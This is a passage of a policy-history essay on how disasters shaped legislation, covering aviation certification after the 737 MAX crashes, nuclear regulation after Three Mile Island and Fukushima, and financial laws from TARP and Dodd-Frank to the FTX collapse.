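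The collision made Curtis hurry, and in April 1957 he issued an interim report (Curtis, 1957) with a draft bill for a temporary Airways Modernization Board, which would develop traffic control equipment for civil and military aircraft. Eisenhower signed the bill on 14 August 1957, and the Eno Center calls it "almost word for word" the draft Curtis had recommended. Curtis wrote the draft after the disaster, but he finished it in nine months because he already had the job, a staff of consultants and the president's backing.

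His final report, in May 1957, recommended a permanent and independent Federal Aviation Agency. In that year's Act, Congress asked for a plan for such an agency by 15 January 1959. In November 1957 the board of the Air Transport Association, which represented the airlines, passed a resolution supporting the idea. By the end of 1957, the president's adviser, Congress and the airlines all supported what became the main provision of a later law.

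Then two more airliners collided with military jets, one near Las Vegas on 21 April 1958, killing 49 people, and one over Maryland on 20 May, killing 12. On 21 May Senator Mike Monroney and Representative Oren Harris introduced bills to create the new agency, and by the next day Monroney's had 33 cosponsors. The administration asked the Senate for two more weeks to prepare its testimony. Quesada, who had succeeded Curtis, used the time to go through the Senate bill line by line. He mainly wanted the agency to report to the president instead of Congress, and military officers to have a part in running it. The committee amended the bill largely as he asked. Both chambers passed it by voice vote, and Eisenhower signed it on 23 August, 95 days after the Maryland collision.

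### How much of the 1958 Act was already planned

Most of the design was ready. Curtis had proposed an independent agency that would manage airspace for civil and military aircraft, absorb the temporary board and take over the writing of safety rules, and the Act did all of this. It is less clear how much of the wording was ready. Time's *Aviation* reported that after the collisions Monroney and his staff analysed the old aviation laws, "scrapped them all and began over again". They can't have done all of that after the Maryland collision, because Monroney introduced his bill the next day, but perhaps they did much of it in the month after Las Vegas. U.S. Congress' *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* (1958) carries the number of Monroney's bill, S. 3880, but a committee can rewrite a bill without changing its number.

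Curtis also proposed that the new agency investigate accidents, but Eisenhower (1958), in his *Special Message to the Congress*, recommended that the Civil Aeronautics Board continue to determine their causes. He argued that the public needed conclusions from a body "divorced from immediate responsibility for traffic control". Congress agreed and left investigations with the board.

The Act is a rare case in which the people involved had said in advance what they would do without a disaster. Eisenhower told Congress that he had meant to send it a proposal early in the next session, and that the Maryland collision had made the need too urgent to wait. On that evidence, the collisions brought the law forward by perhaps a year. Gelder (1959), in *Air Law*, attributes more to the collisions, arguing that it took several tragedies "to awaken Congress and the nation".

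Congress might well have missed the target set in the statute. According to Harris's *Federal Aviation Act (1958)*, reformers had wanted such a law since the early 1950s, but some legislators wanted to give the temporary board time to work. Fewer favoured waiting after the Maryland collision. Representative John Flynt, however, said he had changed his mind because he had learned that the first passenger jets might be flying before the next Congress met, and he wanted the agency to be running by then. Pan American began its jet service that October.

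The airlines got the agency they had endorsed, but they endorsed it six months after Curtis recommended it, and their support may have changed nothing. Senator Edward Thye of Minnesota feared the bill would set up a "dictator" over aviation companies. The political scientist Emmette Redford, whom Harris quotes, gave most of the credit to Monroney. In Redford's account, Monroney had struggled for stronger safety rules within a small policy community, then used the two accidents to win support outside it.

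Some of the response needed no new law. On 23 May the armed services announced they would voluntarily curtail certain flights. Five days later the Civil Aeronautics Board allowed the government to ban visual flying on selected high-altitude routes in all weather. The first five routes opened on 15 June, before the Senate committee began amending its bill.

### Boeing and the certification law of 2018

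The FAA must certify that the design of a new type of aircraft is safe before an airline can fly it. It has long let some of the manufacturer's employees do part of this checking on its behalf, which is called delegation. The argument for delegation is that the FAA has too few engineers to check everything and should concentrate on what is new or risky. The main objection is that these employees depend on the company whose work they are checking.

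Claims Journal (2019) reported that in 2012 Congress told the FAA to consider how to expand delegation, over the objections of some people in the agency. That same year, a committee of mostly industry representatives called for "full utilization of available delegation". A Boeing executive ran the committee with Ali Bahrami, an FAA official who later became a lobbyist and then returned to the FAA as its head of aviation safety.

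The New York Times' *Before Deadly Crashes, Boeing Pushed for Law That Undercut Oversight* (2019) traces how that committee's language got into a statute. The reporters interviewed more than 50 regulators, executives, lobbyists and congressional staff and read drafts of the bill. From 2014, Boeing and its trade associations repeated the same points in meetings, testimony and memos. In a 2015 memo, one trade group asked Congress to "fully implement" delegation and to send disputes automatically to managers at the FAA and the company. Congressional aides used the 2012 report as a reference while drafting the bill, and a House aide in regular contact with Boeing sent early drafts to lobbyists. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, whose state is home to Boeing's main factories, offered an amendment to let companies approve anything of "low and medium risk", and it passed without debate.

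President Trump signed the FAA Reauthorization Act on 5 October 2018. The provisions on certification took up a few paragraphs of its 463 pages. They required the FAA to hand over most certification work at the start of a project, and to investigate or inspect before taking any of it back. Disputes would go up to managers automatically, as proposed in the 2015 memo. A committee of mostly aerospace executives would help judge the agency's performance.

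The FAA had warned that the bill would "not be in the best interest of safety", but its officials could only offer comments because of the same lobbying ban that had hampered the FDA in the 1930s. Boeing, which was free to lobby, reported spending $15 million on lobbying of all kinds in 2018 and had hired outside lobbyists to work on delegation, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019).

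This is unusually good evidence that early lobbying can supply a law's wording, because the reporters could compare the memos, the drafts and the statute. It's also a clear case of quiet politics, since most of the public argument about the bill concerned a failed plan to privatise air traffic control. Supporters of delegation could also point to a strong safety record. US commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 percent over the twenty years before 2018, according to FAA figures cited by the Senate Commerce Committee. Members of both parties backed the provisions, and some probably needed little persuading.

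### The crashes and the law of 2020

On 29 October 2018, 24 days after the signing, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157, for a total of 346. In both crashes, an automated system designed to help avoid stalls activated wrongly and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The new law can't have caused the crashes, because the FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017 under the old rules. But the FAA already delegated a great deal under those rules, and the crashes made it hard to defend a law that expanded delegation.

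The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure started an investigation within days of the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. Over 18 months its staff held two dozen official interviews and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It attributes the poor oversight to regulatory capture. The committee's Democratic staff alone wrote the report. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

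Congress nevertheless passed a reform, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020 as part of a much larger spending bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021), the Act required manufacturers to run formal safety management systems, made it illegal to put undue pressure on employees who check designs for the FAA, and required the FAA to review its assumptions about how pilots react to alarms. It also repealed two provisions of the 2018 law, which had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation.

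Boeing spent years preparing for the 2018 law, which lasted intact for a little over two years. Once reporters had described that preparation, it also became evidence against the company. Much of the 2020 Act seems to respond to problems that investigators identified after the crashes, which counts against the claim that laws passed after disasters are mostly text written beforehand. Some legislators also changed their positions. Rick Larsen, a Democrat from Boeing's home state, had voted for the 2018 law, but by October 2019 he wanted to take some certification work "out of the hands of industry", and he helped lead the House investigation. Certification had never divided the parties as guns do, so he could reverse himself with less political risk.

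The 2020 Act also barred the FAA from approving a new airliner after 27 December 2022 unless its cockpit had a modern alerting system, which ranks warnings so that pilots know what to deal with first. The 737's alerting system was an older design. Boeing had expected approval for the last two versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, before the deadline, but both were delayed.

Boeing asked Congress to extend the deadline, arguing that pilots who switch between versions of the MAX are safer if the cockpits match. Its chief executive said the company might have to cancel the MAX 10. Relatives of people killed in the MAX crashes opposed any extension, much as the families of those killed in the 2009 Colgan crash had fought for a rule on pilots' flying hours. An attempt to attach the extension to the annual defence bill failed. Supporters then put it in the year-end spending bill, which President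 Biden signed on 29 December 2022, two days after the deadline.

This time the company had to agree to two extra safety features in return, for both new MAX aircraft and those already in service. Cantwell, who by then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had insisted on them. The episode still shows that changing one technical provision is much easier than fighting a whole law. Few voters had a view on cockpit alerts, and the spending bill had to pass.

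### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water. Operators misread their instruments and made the accident worse, and part of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but around 140,000 people left the area. Two weeks later President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate.

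Kemeny's commission reported on 30 October. It concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made so many mistakes. It said the worst problem was the belief among companies and regulators that the plants were already safe. It called for fundamental changes in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, including replacing its five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more power.

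The commission also told the industry to set standards for how companies run their plants, and to have someone independent check them. Utility executives had no plan of this kind when the accident happened in March, but by then they had announced a body to do this, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Instead of designing an alternative, the commission suggested that the "recently created" institute might be suitable for the job. INPO formally began work in December 1979, less than nine months after the accident.

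INPO sends teams to every American nuclear plant, usually about every two years. The teams include engineers and managers on loan from other companies, who have often run a control room themselves. They watch the staff at work and give the plant a grade. INPO keeps the reports confidential but tells chief executives, in front of their peers, how their plants compare with the others. The grades also affect what companies pay for insurance.

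This private system did not forestall public rules in its first years. The NRC issued a long list of new requirements on training, control rooms and equipment, and in 1980 it required emergency plans for the area around each plant. A regulator can do a great deal under its existing powers, and the NRC did so even though Congress passed nothing as sweeping as the drug laws. Attention in Congress soon faded, as Kahn's count of hearings showed.

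The best evidence that INPO delayed a binding rule comes from training. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or other guidance on training plant workers. The NRC responded in 1985 with a policy statement that relied on INPO's programme for accrediting training courses. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had required something binding. The NRC issued a rule in 1993, about eight years after its policy statement. The rule required much the same approach to training that INPO already used, and the NRC continued to accept INPO's accreditation.

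INPO also depended on the NRC, the regulator it was supposed to make less necessary. For years it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism carried weight with the owner's directors only after the shutdown, and the company's top executives left the following year. Peer pressure seems to have worked on most companies most of the time, but a company that didn't care what its peers thought could ignore it until a public authority stepped in.

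### Chernobyl and two conventions in five months

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation two days later. Fallout spread across much of Europe, and the authorities eventually moved more than 300,000 people from their homes.

On 26 September, five months after the explosion, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One obliges a country to warn others of a nuclear accident that could send significant radiation across a border. The other sets out how countries can ask for and offer help. The warning convention came into force a month later. Treaties normally take years, and these needed agreement from both sides of the Cold War.

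The negotiators could work so quickly partly because they already had drafts. The IAEA had published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents and sharing information in January 1985. Governments had treated both as voluntary, and the Soviet Union did not act on them after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. That summer, officials and experts met in Vienna for four weeks and turned the guidelines into treaty text. In this case, old text clearly did get into the new law, though officials and specialists had prepared it, not companies.

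The guidelines dealt with what happens after an accident, which helps explain why the conventions were limited to that too. Neither convention set safety standards for reactors or made the Soviet Union compensate its neighbours, and countries did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994. Countries could still choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Governments agreed fastest on the duties that burdened them least, and they might not have used a draft of a stricter treaty.

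Fukushima supports that suspicion. The 2011 accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was at least as capable as it had been in 1986, but this time its members adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the 1994 convention that would have required countries to upgrade old reactors. Switzerland had a ready text, a disaster to justify it and an institution in which to propose it, but too few governments wanted the obligation. Several, including that of the United States, opposed the amendment, and in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

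### Fukushima and the American equipment plan

The tsunami that hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011 knocked out nearly all its electrical power. The operators could not keep the fuel cool, and three reactors melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a task force of its own staff to study what the accident meant for American plants, and in July 2011 the task force made twelve main recommendations. The most ambitious was to replace what it called a "patchwork" of requirements for very unlikely accidents with a single consistent framework.

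American nuclear companies acted before the NRC had turned any of this into orders. In December 2011 their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposed a plan called FLEX. Each plant would keep portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables in several places on the site, so that no single flood or earthquake was likely to destroy them all. Plants could also request more equipment from regional depots. Companies started buying the equipment that winter. The NRC issued its orders on 12 March 2012, and in August it endorsed the industry's guidance, with some clarifications, as an acceptable way to comply.

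Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that companies were buying pumps before the NRC had decided how robust the pumps had to be. They argued that the NRC would find it harder to demand anything better once companies had spent the money. Much of the equipment was of ordinary commercial quality, while a reactor's permanent safety systems have to meet much stricter standards.

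A comparison of the order with the task force's report gives the charge some support. The task force wanted plants to survive eight hours without electrical power using installed equipment, and 72 hours without outside help. The order kept the stages, with installed equipment first, then portable equipment, then outside help, but set no number of hours for them. Each company could work out its own timings and defend them to the NRC.

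But the idea behind FLEX was ten years old and came partly from the regulator. After the September 11 attacks, the NRC had ordered plants to prepare portable equipment for large fires and explosions, and the task force recommended protecting that equipment from natural disasters and adding more. FLEX was also faster to carry out, because plants could have extra pumps within a year or two, while rebuilding permanent safety systems might have taken a decade. The industry probably had more influence over how strict the requirement was than over whether there would be one.

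Two later decisions show more clearly what companies kept out of the rules. In 2012 the NRC's staff recommended that 31 reactors of designs similar to Fukushima's install filters on their emergency vents to trap radioactive material. The industry preferred to let each plant choose its own method. In 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents but not filters, and in 2015 they dropped the idea of a filtering rule. In January 2019 they voted three to two to remove a central requirement from the final rule on portable equipment. The requirement would have made plants prepare for the floods and earthquakes identified as possible in new studies, which at some sites were worse than the original designers had assumed. The majority thought the NRC could deal with those hazards plant by plant. The vote came nearly eight years after the tsunami, and hardly anyone outside the industry and its critics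 noticed it.

### What the Japanese parliament found

In Japan, the nuclear companies had influenced regulation before the Fukushima accident. Parliament set up the first independent commission in its history to investigate the disaster, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In its report of 5 July 2012, the commission called the disaster "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power and relied on the companies for expertise.

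In one of the commission's examples, a government safety panel considered in the early 1990s whether plants should have to prepare for long power failures like the one that later destroyed the reactors. The panel decided that they needn't, and asked the operators to write the justification. The commission also found that the regulator had learned of the portable equipment the United States required after September 11 but hadn't told the operators to adopt it. The commission thought the accident might have been preventable if TEPCO had adopted this equipment.

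This influence turned out to be ruinously expensive for the companies. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped, at least for a time. In June parliament passed a law creating a new regulator that was more independent of ministers and could apply new standards to old plants. Parliament worked mainly from competing bills by the government and the opposition. The commission's report, which gave the best account of what had gone wrong, came out two weeks after the law passed, too late to supply its text.

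### Why the two industries prepare differently

This timing is less of a problem in aviation, because a permanent body investigates crashes. In 1967 Congress moved the job of finding their causes from the Civil Aeronautics Board to a new National Transportation Safety Board. The board can't make rules, but it publishes recommendations after each investigation, and those that the FAA doesn't adopt remain available as ready-made proposals. The people who write them don't sell aircraft and have no past approvals to defend.

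Aviation investigators also get more practice, since aircraft crash more often than reactors melt down. In December 1960, two years after the FAA opened, a collision over New York killed more than 130 people. One of the airliners had a faulty navigation receiver that air traffic control didn't know about. Within about two months, the FAA required pilots flying on instruments to report such faults. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, President Carter had to create a commission, and after Fukushima the NRC relied on its own staff to judge whether its rules were adequate.

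Nuclear companies have a stronger reason to watch one another. An accident at one plant makes the public doubt them all, and it can also cost the other owners money. Under a 1957 law, each plant carries private insurance and the owners of all reactors share the cost of a very large accident at any one of them. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a post by SWK for people considering similar rules for AI developers, gives figures from about 2022. Private insurance would cover the first $450 million of damage outside the plant. Owners would then have to contribute up to about $131 million for each reactor they operate, or roughly $12.45 billion for 95 reactors. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe about $1.31 billion for an accident at another company's plant. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also made companies insure the cost of cleaning up their own sites.

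Aircraft makers share less of the damage from an accident than nuclear companies do. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, Airbus could keep delivering planes, and it had no financial reason to send engineers to check Boeing's work. Boeing is also large enough to lobby for what it wants without persuading other companies to pay, so Olson's collective action problem hardly arises. Boeing had reason to seek a law that suited its own production schedule, whereas nuclear companies had reason to agree on a common plan.

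Small groups of companies that share a reputation can behave very differently, however. American nuclear companies inspected one another, while Japanese ones helped persuade their regulator that a serious accident was too unlikely to prepare for. The American companies had just been through an accident and faced a regulator that sometimes shut plants, as it did Peach Bottom, so they weren't necessarily more public-spirited.

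## Finance: the rescue of 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act and the collapse of FTX

In April 2008 two US Treasury officials finished a ten-page memo on what the government could do if the banking system began to collapse. In September the Treasury sent Congress three pages of draft law, and on 3 October Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The memo, the draft and the final law are related, but less closely than popular accounts tend to suggest. Gabsherm writes that the Treasury drafted the three pages months before the crisis. McCormick (2023), in *Break the Glass*, writes that the April memo "formed the bones" of TARP.

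### The April memo, the three pages and the law

Phillip Swagel, an economist, and Neel Kashkari, a former banker, wrote the memo. Swagel (2009) recalls that they wrote it around the time the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, and that it went through more than a dozen versions in talks with the Federal Reserve. It set out four options. The government could buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a federal guarantee. Swagel and Kashkari had in mind a fund of $500 billion. In an interview for Marketplace's *The man in charge of TARP* (2018), Kashkari described the memo as "No details just concepts".

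Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought the ideas reasonable but set the memo aside. The economy was still growing, and Swagel found it "unimaginable" that Congress would provide such a fund. Three other Treasury insiders, Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), write in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that officials also feared that asking Congress for emergency powers and being refused might cause the collapse they were trying to prevent. The memo is therefore a good example of preparing for a disaster but a poor example of advance engagement, because its authors kept it from the legislators who would have to vote on it.

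The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Three days later Paulson and Bernanke warned congressional leaders that the financial system was in danger, and on 20 September the Treasury sent Congress its *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008). The proposal covers only mortgage assets issued "on or before September 17, 2008", so at least that line dates from the week the Treasury sent it. The amount was new too. Kashkari agreed with his interviewer that the Treasury had more or less pulled the $700 billion out of thin air, and said that Paulson judged how much Congress would accept.

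Kashkari may have added to the confusion. Five days after the law passed, he told The Pennsylvania Gazette that the plan "began germinating six-to-nine months ago". The idea did date from then, but a reader could easily think he meant the draft.

Congress then made the text much longer. The draft that negotiators released on 28 September ran to 110 pages, according to beSpacific (2008). The House rejected the bill the next day by 228 to 205, and the Dow Jones index fell 777 points. Kashkari recalls members saying that calls from constituents ran 99 to 1 against the rescue before the market fell and closer to even afterwards. Senate leaders added tax breaks and a higher limit on deposit insurance, and the House passed the new version by 263 to 171. The final law was 451 pages long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Approval of bailout comes amid signs*.

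| | April memo | Proposal of 20 September | Law of 3 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 pages | 3 pages | 451 pages |
| Size of the fund | $500 billion | $700 billion | $700 billion, released in stages |
| Buy mortgage assets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insure mortgage assets | Yes | No | Yes |
| Buy stakes in banks | Yes | No | Yes, under a broad definition |
| Help for homeowners | Refinancing with a guarantee | No | Changes to mortgages, and tax relief |

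In substance, the law looks more like the April memo than the three pages do, but Congress may not have used the memo. Eric Cantor, the House Republican who wrote the insurance provision, had presumably never seen the Treasury's private options paper. The Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil* (2009) lists insurance, stakes in banks and help for homeowners among the alternatives proposed at the time. Several people can think of the same few remedies for a banking crisis, which is a reason to trust matching words more than matching ideas as evidence of a law's origins.

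The broad definition turned out to matter most. Besides mortgage assets, the law let the Treasury buy "any other financial instrument" that it judged necessary for financial stability, after consulting the Federal Reserve. Jester and colleagues had doubted that buying mortgage assets would be enough, and had wanted wide authority. Advisers told the Treasury that it couldn't run even test auctions for mortgage assets until December. Eleven days after the law passed, the Treasury announced that it would instead put $250 billion into bank shares. Buying bank shares had been one of the April options, and the officials who designed the scheme had been thinking about it on and off since the spring.

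Congress made many other changes to the Treasury's text, which would have barred any court from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. The law instead created a special inspector general and a congressional oversight panel, limited executives' pay, and gave the government a claim on future gains in the companies it helped. Swagel thinks some additions were harmful, such as a rule against buying an asset for more than the seller had paid, but he considers the core unchanged. The officials got the money and most of the discretion they had asked for.

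Their advantage came partly from how bad the alternative to the rescue looked, as Romer and Rosenthal's model would predict. On 29 September many voters didn't yet believe that the alternative was very bad, but the stock market's fall that afternoon persuaded some of them. Mian and colleagues' study of the votes suggests that campaign money from the financial industry may also have helped.

### How Warren's essay became an agency

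The rescue kept banks open but left the rules on lending much as they were. Elizabeth Warren, a law professor at Harvard, had already proposed changing those rules in *Unsafe at Any Rate*, an essay published in a small policy journal in the summer of 2007. She pointed out that a family could get a mortgage with a one-in-five chance of putting them on the street, though nobody could buy a toaster with the same chance of burning down the house. She proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission, modelled on the agency that checks the safety of consumer goods.

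Warren first shared the idea in a working paper with a research group at the Tobin Project, which brings academics together to work on public problems. John Edwards included the proposal in his presidential campaign platform, according to Democracy's *A Proposal to Protect Your Wallet*. Weeks after the bank rescue, Warren and Tyagi (2008) made the case again in Harper's, in *Protect Financial Consumers*. Warren soon gained an official role as well, when congressional leaders appointed her to the oversight panel that the rescue law had created, and she became its chair.

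*Financial Product Safety Commission notes and sources* (2009) records that by the summer of 2009 members of Congress had introduced bills for such a commission in both chambers, and that President Obama had proposed a Consumer Financial Protection Agency as part of a wider reform. Obama signed that reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. The Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

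The bureau differed from both proposals. Legislators placed it inside the Federal Reserve, with a single director instead of a commission. They dropped the administration's plan to make lenders offer simple, standard products alongside complicated ones. They also exempted most car dealers and left the examination of smaller banks to the existing regulators. But the bureau got its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress couldn't cut its funding through the annual spending bills. Opponents especially objected to this arrangement. The Washington Free Beacon's *We Got a Vast, Unaccountable, Unconstitutional Agency* (2017) complained of 1,600 officials with a $600 million budget, "all because Elizabeth Warren compared mortgages to toasters".

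Warren's agency is about the best example of an outsider's prepared proposal becoming law after a disaster. Her essay predates the crisis, and even the bureau's opponents trace it to her. But a critic of lenders was in an unusually good position in 2009, because Democrats held the White House and large majorities in both chambers of Congress. Warren noted in 2011 that of the ideas published in such journals, "not so many make it into law".

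Officials had a plan ready here too. In March 2008 Paulson's Treasury published a blueprint for reorganising financial regulation, which it had begun before Bear Stearns failed. Congress did not adopt most of it, but Dodd-Frank carried out one of its recommendations by merging the weak regulator of savings banks into the main bank regulator.

### The Volcker rule, before and after it became law

Another part of Dodd-Frank shows how much can remain undecided when the president signs a law. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, wanted to stop banks with government-insured deposits from trading for their own profit (proprietary trading). In January 2009 a group of senior financiers and academics published a version of the idea in a report he had led. Neither the administration nor Democratic leaders took it up. The House bill of December 2009 let the Federal Reserve ban such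 trading only if it saw a threat.

Public anger over bank bonuses changed the politics of financial reform. On 19 January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won a Senate seat in Massachusetts that Democrats had held for decades, and two days later Obama endorsed what he called the Volcker rule. Krawiec, in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, describes the rule as a political concession. Brown's election also helped weaken the rule. Democrats needed his vote, and he reportedly used it to win exceptions for financial firms in his state, including one that let banks put up to 3 percent of their core capital into hedge funds and private equity funds.

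The ban that passed had nine exceptions. One allowed market-making, in which a bank buys and sells so that its customers can trade, and another allowed hedging, in which a bank trades to offset a risk it already has. Both can look exactly like proprietary trading from the outside, and the main difference is the trader's intent. Five agencies had to decide which trades the exceptions covered.

Krawiec could see who approached the agencies because they had started publishing logs of their meetings on Dodd-Frank. She counted contacts about the Volcker rule from the day Obama signed the law to 11 October 2011, when the agencies published a proposed rule.

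| Who met the agencies | Contacts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and other financial institutions | 351 | 78.2% |
| Law firms acting for the industry | 35 | 7.8% |
| Financial trade groups, lobbyists and advisers | 32 | 7.1% |
| Public interest, labour and research groups | 19 | 4.2% |
| Volcker, and the rule's two sponsors in the Senate, with their staff | 12 | 2.7% |

The industry's share of the contacts is 93.1 percent. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27, nearly as many as the 31 for everyone on the other side. Krawiec appears to count each organisation at a meeting as a separate contact, so the figures need some care. She recorded four contacts when four labour organisations met officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) together, and 27 financial institutions attended one meeting with the SEC's chairman. The Nation's *The Volcker Rule* gives a lower count for the whole three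 years up to the final rule, with at least 111 meetings for Wall Street groups and 18 for reformers. The industry's share is still about 86 percent on those figures.

Reformers produced far more letters than the financial companies did. Before the agencies began drafting, a council of regulators invited comments and received roughly 8,000, of which 7,316 were almost identical copies of a letter organised by advocacy groups. Another 515 came from citizens writing in their own words, who were mostly furious with the banks and did not discuss how to define a trading account. The financial companies' letters were few, long and carefully researched. An official who had to write the definition by a deadline would have found them much more useful, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying would predict.

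The industry was also more united than it had looked in Congress. Krawiec thought hedge funds might welcome a rule that weakened their competitors, but they mainly worried about losing the banks' investments. Large investors, whom the rule was supposed to protect from conflicts of interest, hardly took part. Demos' *Wall Street's Backlash Against Reform* describes a meeting in which asset managers told three House Democrats that the proposal would slow bond trading. One of them, Joe Crowley, asked why the official who ran New York's state pension fund wasn't complaining. The managers replied that they had a closer view of the markets than the funds that hired them.

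A review in Jotwell places the study among those that find rulemaking "systemically biased" towards regulated companies. Krawiec says only that she measured attempts at influence and left their effect for later work. The final rule of December 2013 supports her caution. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades that its London office described as hedging, and the agencies then defined hedging more strictly than they had proposed. The Nation concluded that the outnumbered reformers had "made a real difference", though the trading loss probably helped them at least as much as their 18 meetings did.

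About a decade after the crisis, banks regained some of what they had lost under the Volcker Rule. In 2018 Congress exempted most small banks from it, and in 2019 and 2020 the agencies loosened its tests for proprietary trading and its limits on investing in funds.

The Volcker rule was one of 398 rules that Dodd-Frank required. Nearly three years after the act passed, agencies had written 38 percent of them, according to Common Dreams (2013). Each unwritten rule gave companies another chance to argue, usually on a subject too technical to attract much press coverage. A bank that had failed to stop the act in July 2010 could spend years trying to influence how agencies interpreted it, while legislators who had wanted a strong law could take credit for it and move on. The delay can hurt reformers even when a rule comes out well, because they have to keep paying experts after their donors have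 lost interest. Disputes over a law can also continue long after it passes. In 2025, fifteen years after creating the consumer bureau, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by nearly half.

### The crypto company that lobbied for its own regulation

Sam Bankman-Fried tried to build in about two years the kind of relationships in Washington that the banks had spent decades building. He ran FTX, an exchange where customers traded bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. In 2021 and 2022 he testified to three congressional committees and met regulators repeatedly. He gave roughly $40 million in disclosed contributions for the 2022 elections, mostly to Democrats, while another FTX executive gave more than $20 million to Republicans. Prosecutors later put the total from FTX's leaders at over $100 million and said that much of it was customers' money.

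Bankman-Fried wanted Congress to pass the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Agriculture Committee, introduced it in August 2022, three months after the large cryptocurrency Terra collapsed. The bill would have put trading in bitcoin and similar assets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency that most crypto companies preferred to the SEC. It would also have required exchanges to register and keep customers' money separate from their own. A large exchange that already had lawyers and friends at the CFTC could expect to do well under such a law, so its support for the bill is consistent with Stigler's theory of regulation. This advantage made others in crypto suspicious. They feared that the bill would shut out trading software that no single company controls, and some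 called it Bankman-Fried's bill.

In early November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. Bankman-Fried had let his own trading firm use it. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

FTX's collapse would have been an ideal policy window for any other advocate. It was sudden, it hurt large numbers of people, and a pending bill with sponsors from both parties would have banned what FTX had done. On 1 December the CFTC's chairman, Rostin Behnam, urged senators to act. He could point out that customers of LedgerX, a part of FTX that his agency did regulate, still had their money. But he also had to explain why he and his staff had met Bankman-Fried's team ten times in 14 months. Members who had taken FTX's donations were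 giving them away. The bill never got out of committee and expired with that Congress in January 2023.

The bill Bankman-Fried backed might have failed even if FTX had survived. Congress had less than five months to pass it, in an election year, and part of the crypto industry opposed it. Some critics of crypto also opposed any special law, because they thought federal rules would make a bad product look respectable. Still, the collapse turned Bankman-Fried's support from the bill's main asset into its main problem. Boeing had a similar problem when reporters traced the 2018 certification law to its lobbying. Enron, whose failure helped bring about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, had also been a generous donor.

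The collapse of FTX also hurt people who had nothing to do with crypto. Bankman-Fried had been the main funder of Guarding Against Pandemics, a group run by his brother that lobbied Congress to spend billions on preventing the next outbreak. The group was doing roughly what advocates of early preparation recommend, but it lost his funding because of a disaster he had caused in an unrelated field.

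### What happened to crypto law afterwards

The rest of the industry recovered quickly. In 2023 the SEC sued several of the largest exchanges, and the survivors started spending heavily on politics. Fairshake, a group of political committees funded mostly by the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent about $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. Roughly $40 million of that went towards defeating Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the sceptical chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. In May 2024 the House had already passed a bill to give the CFTC much of the power that the 2022 bill would have given it, by 279 votes to 136, with 71 Democrats in favour.

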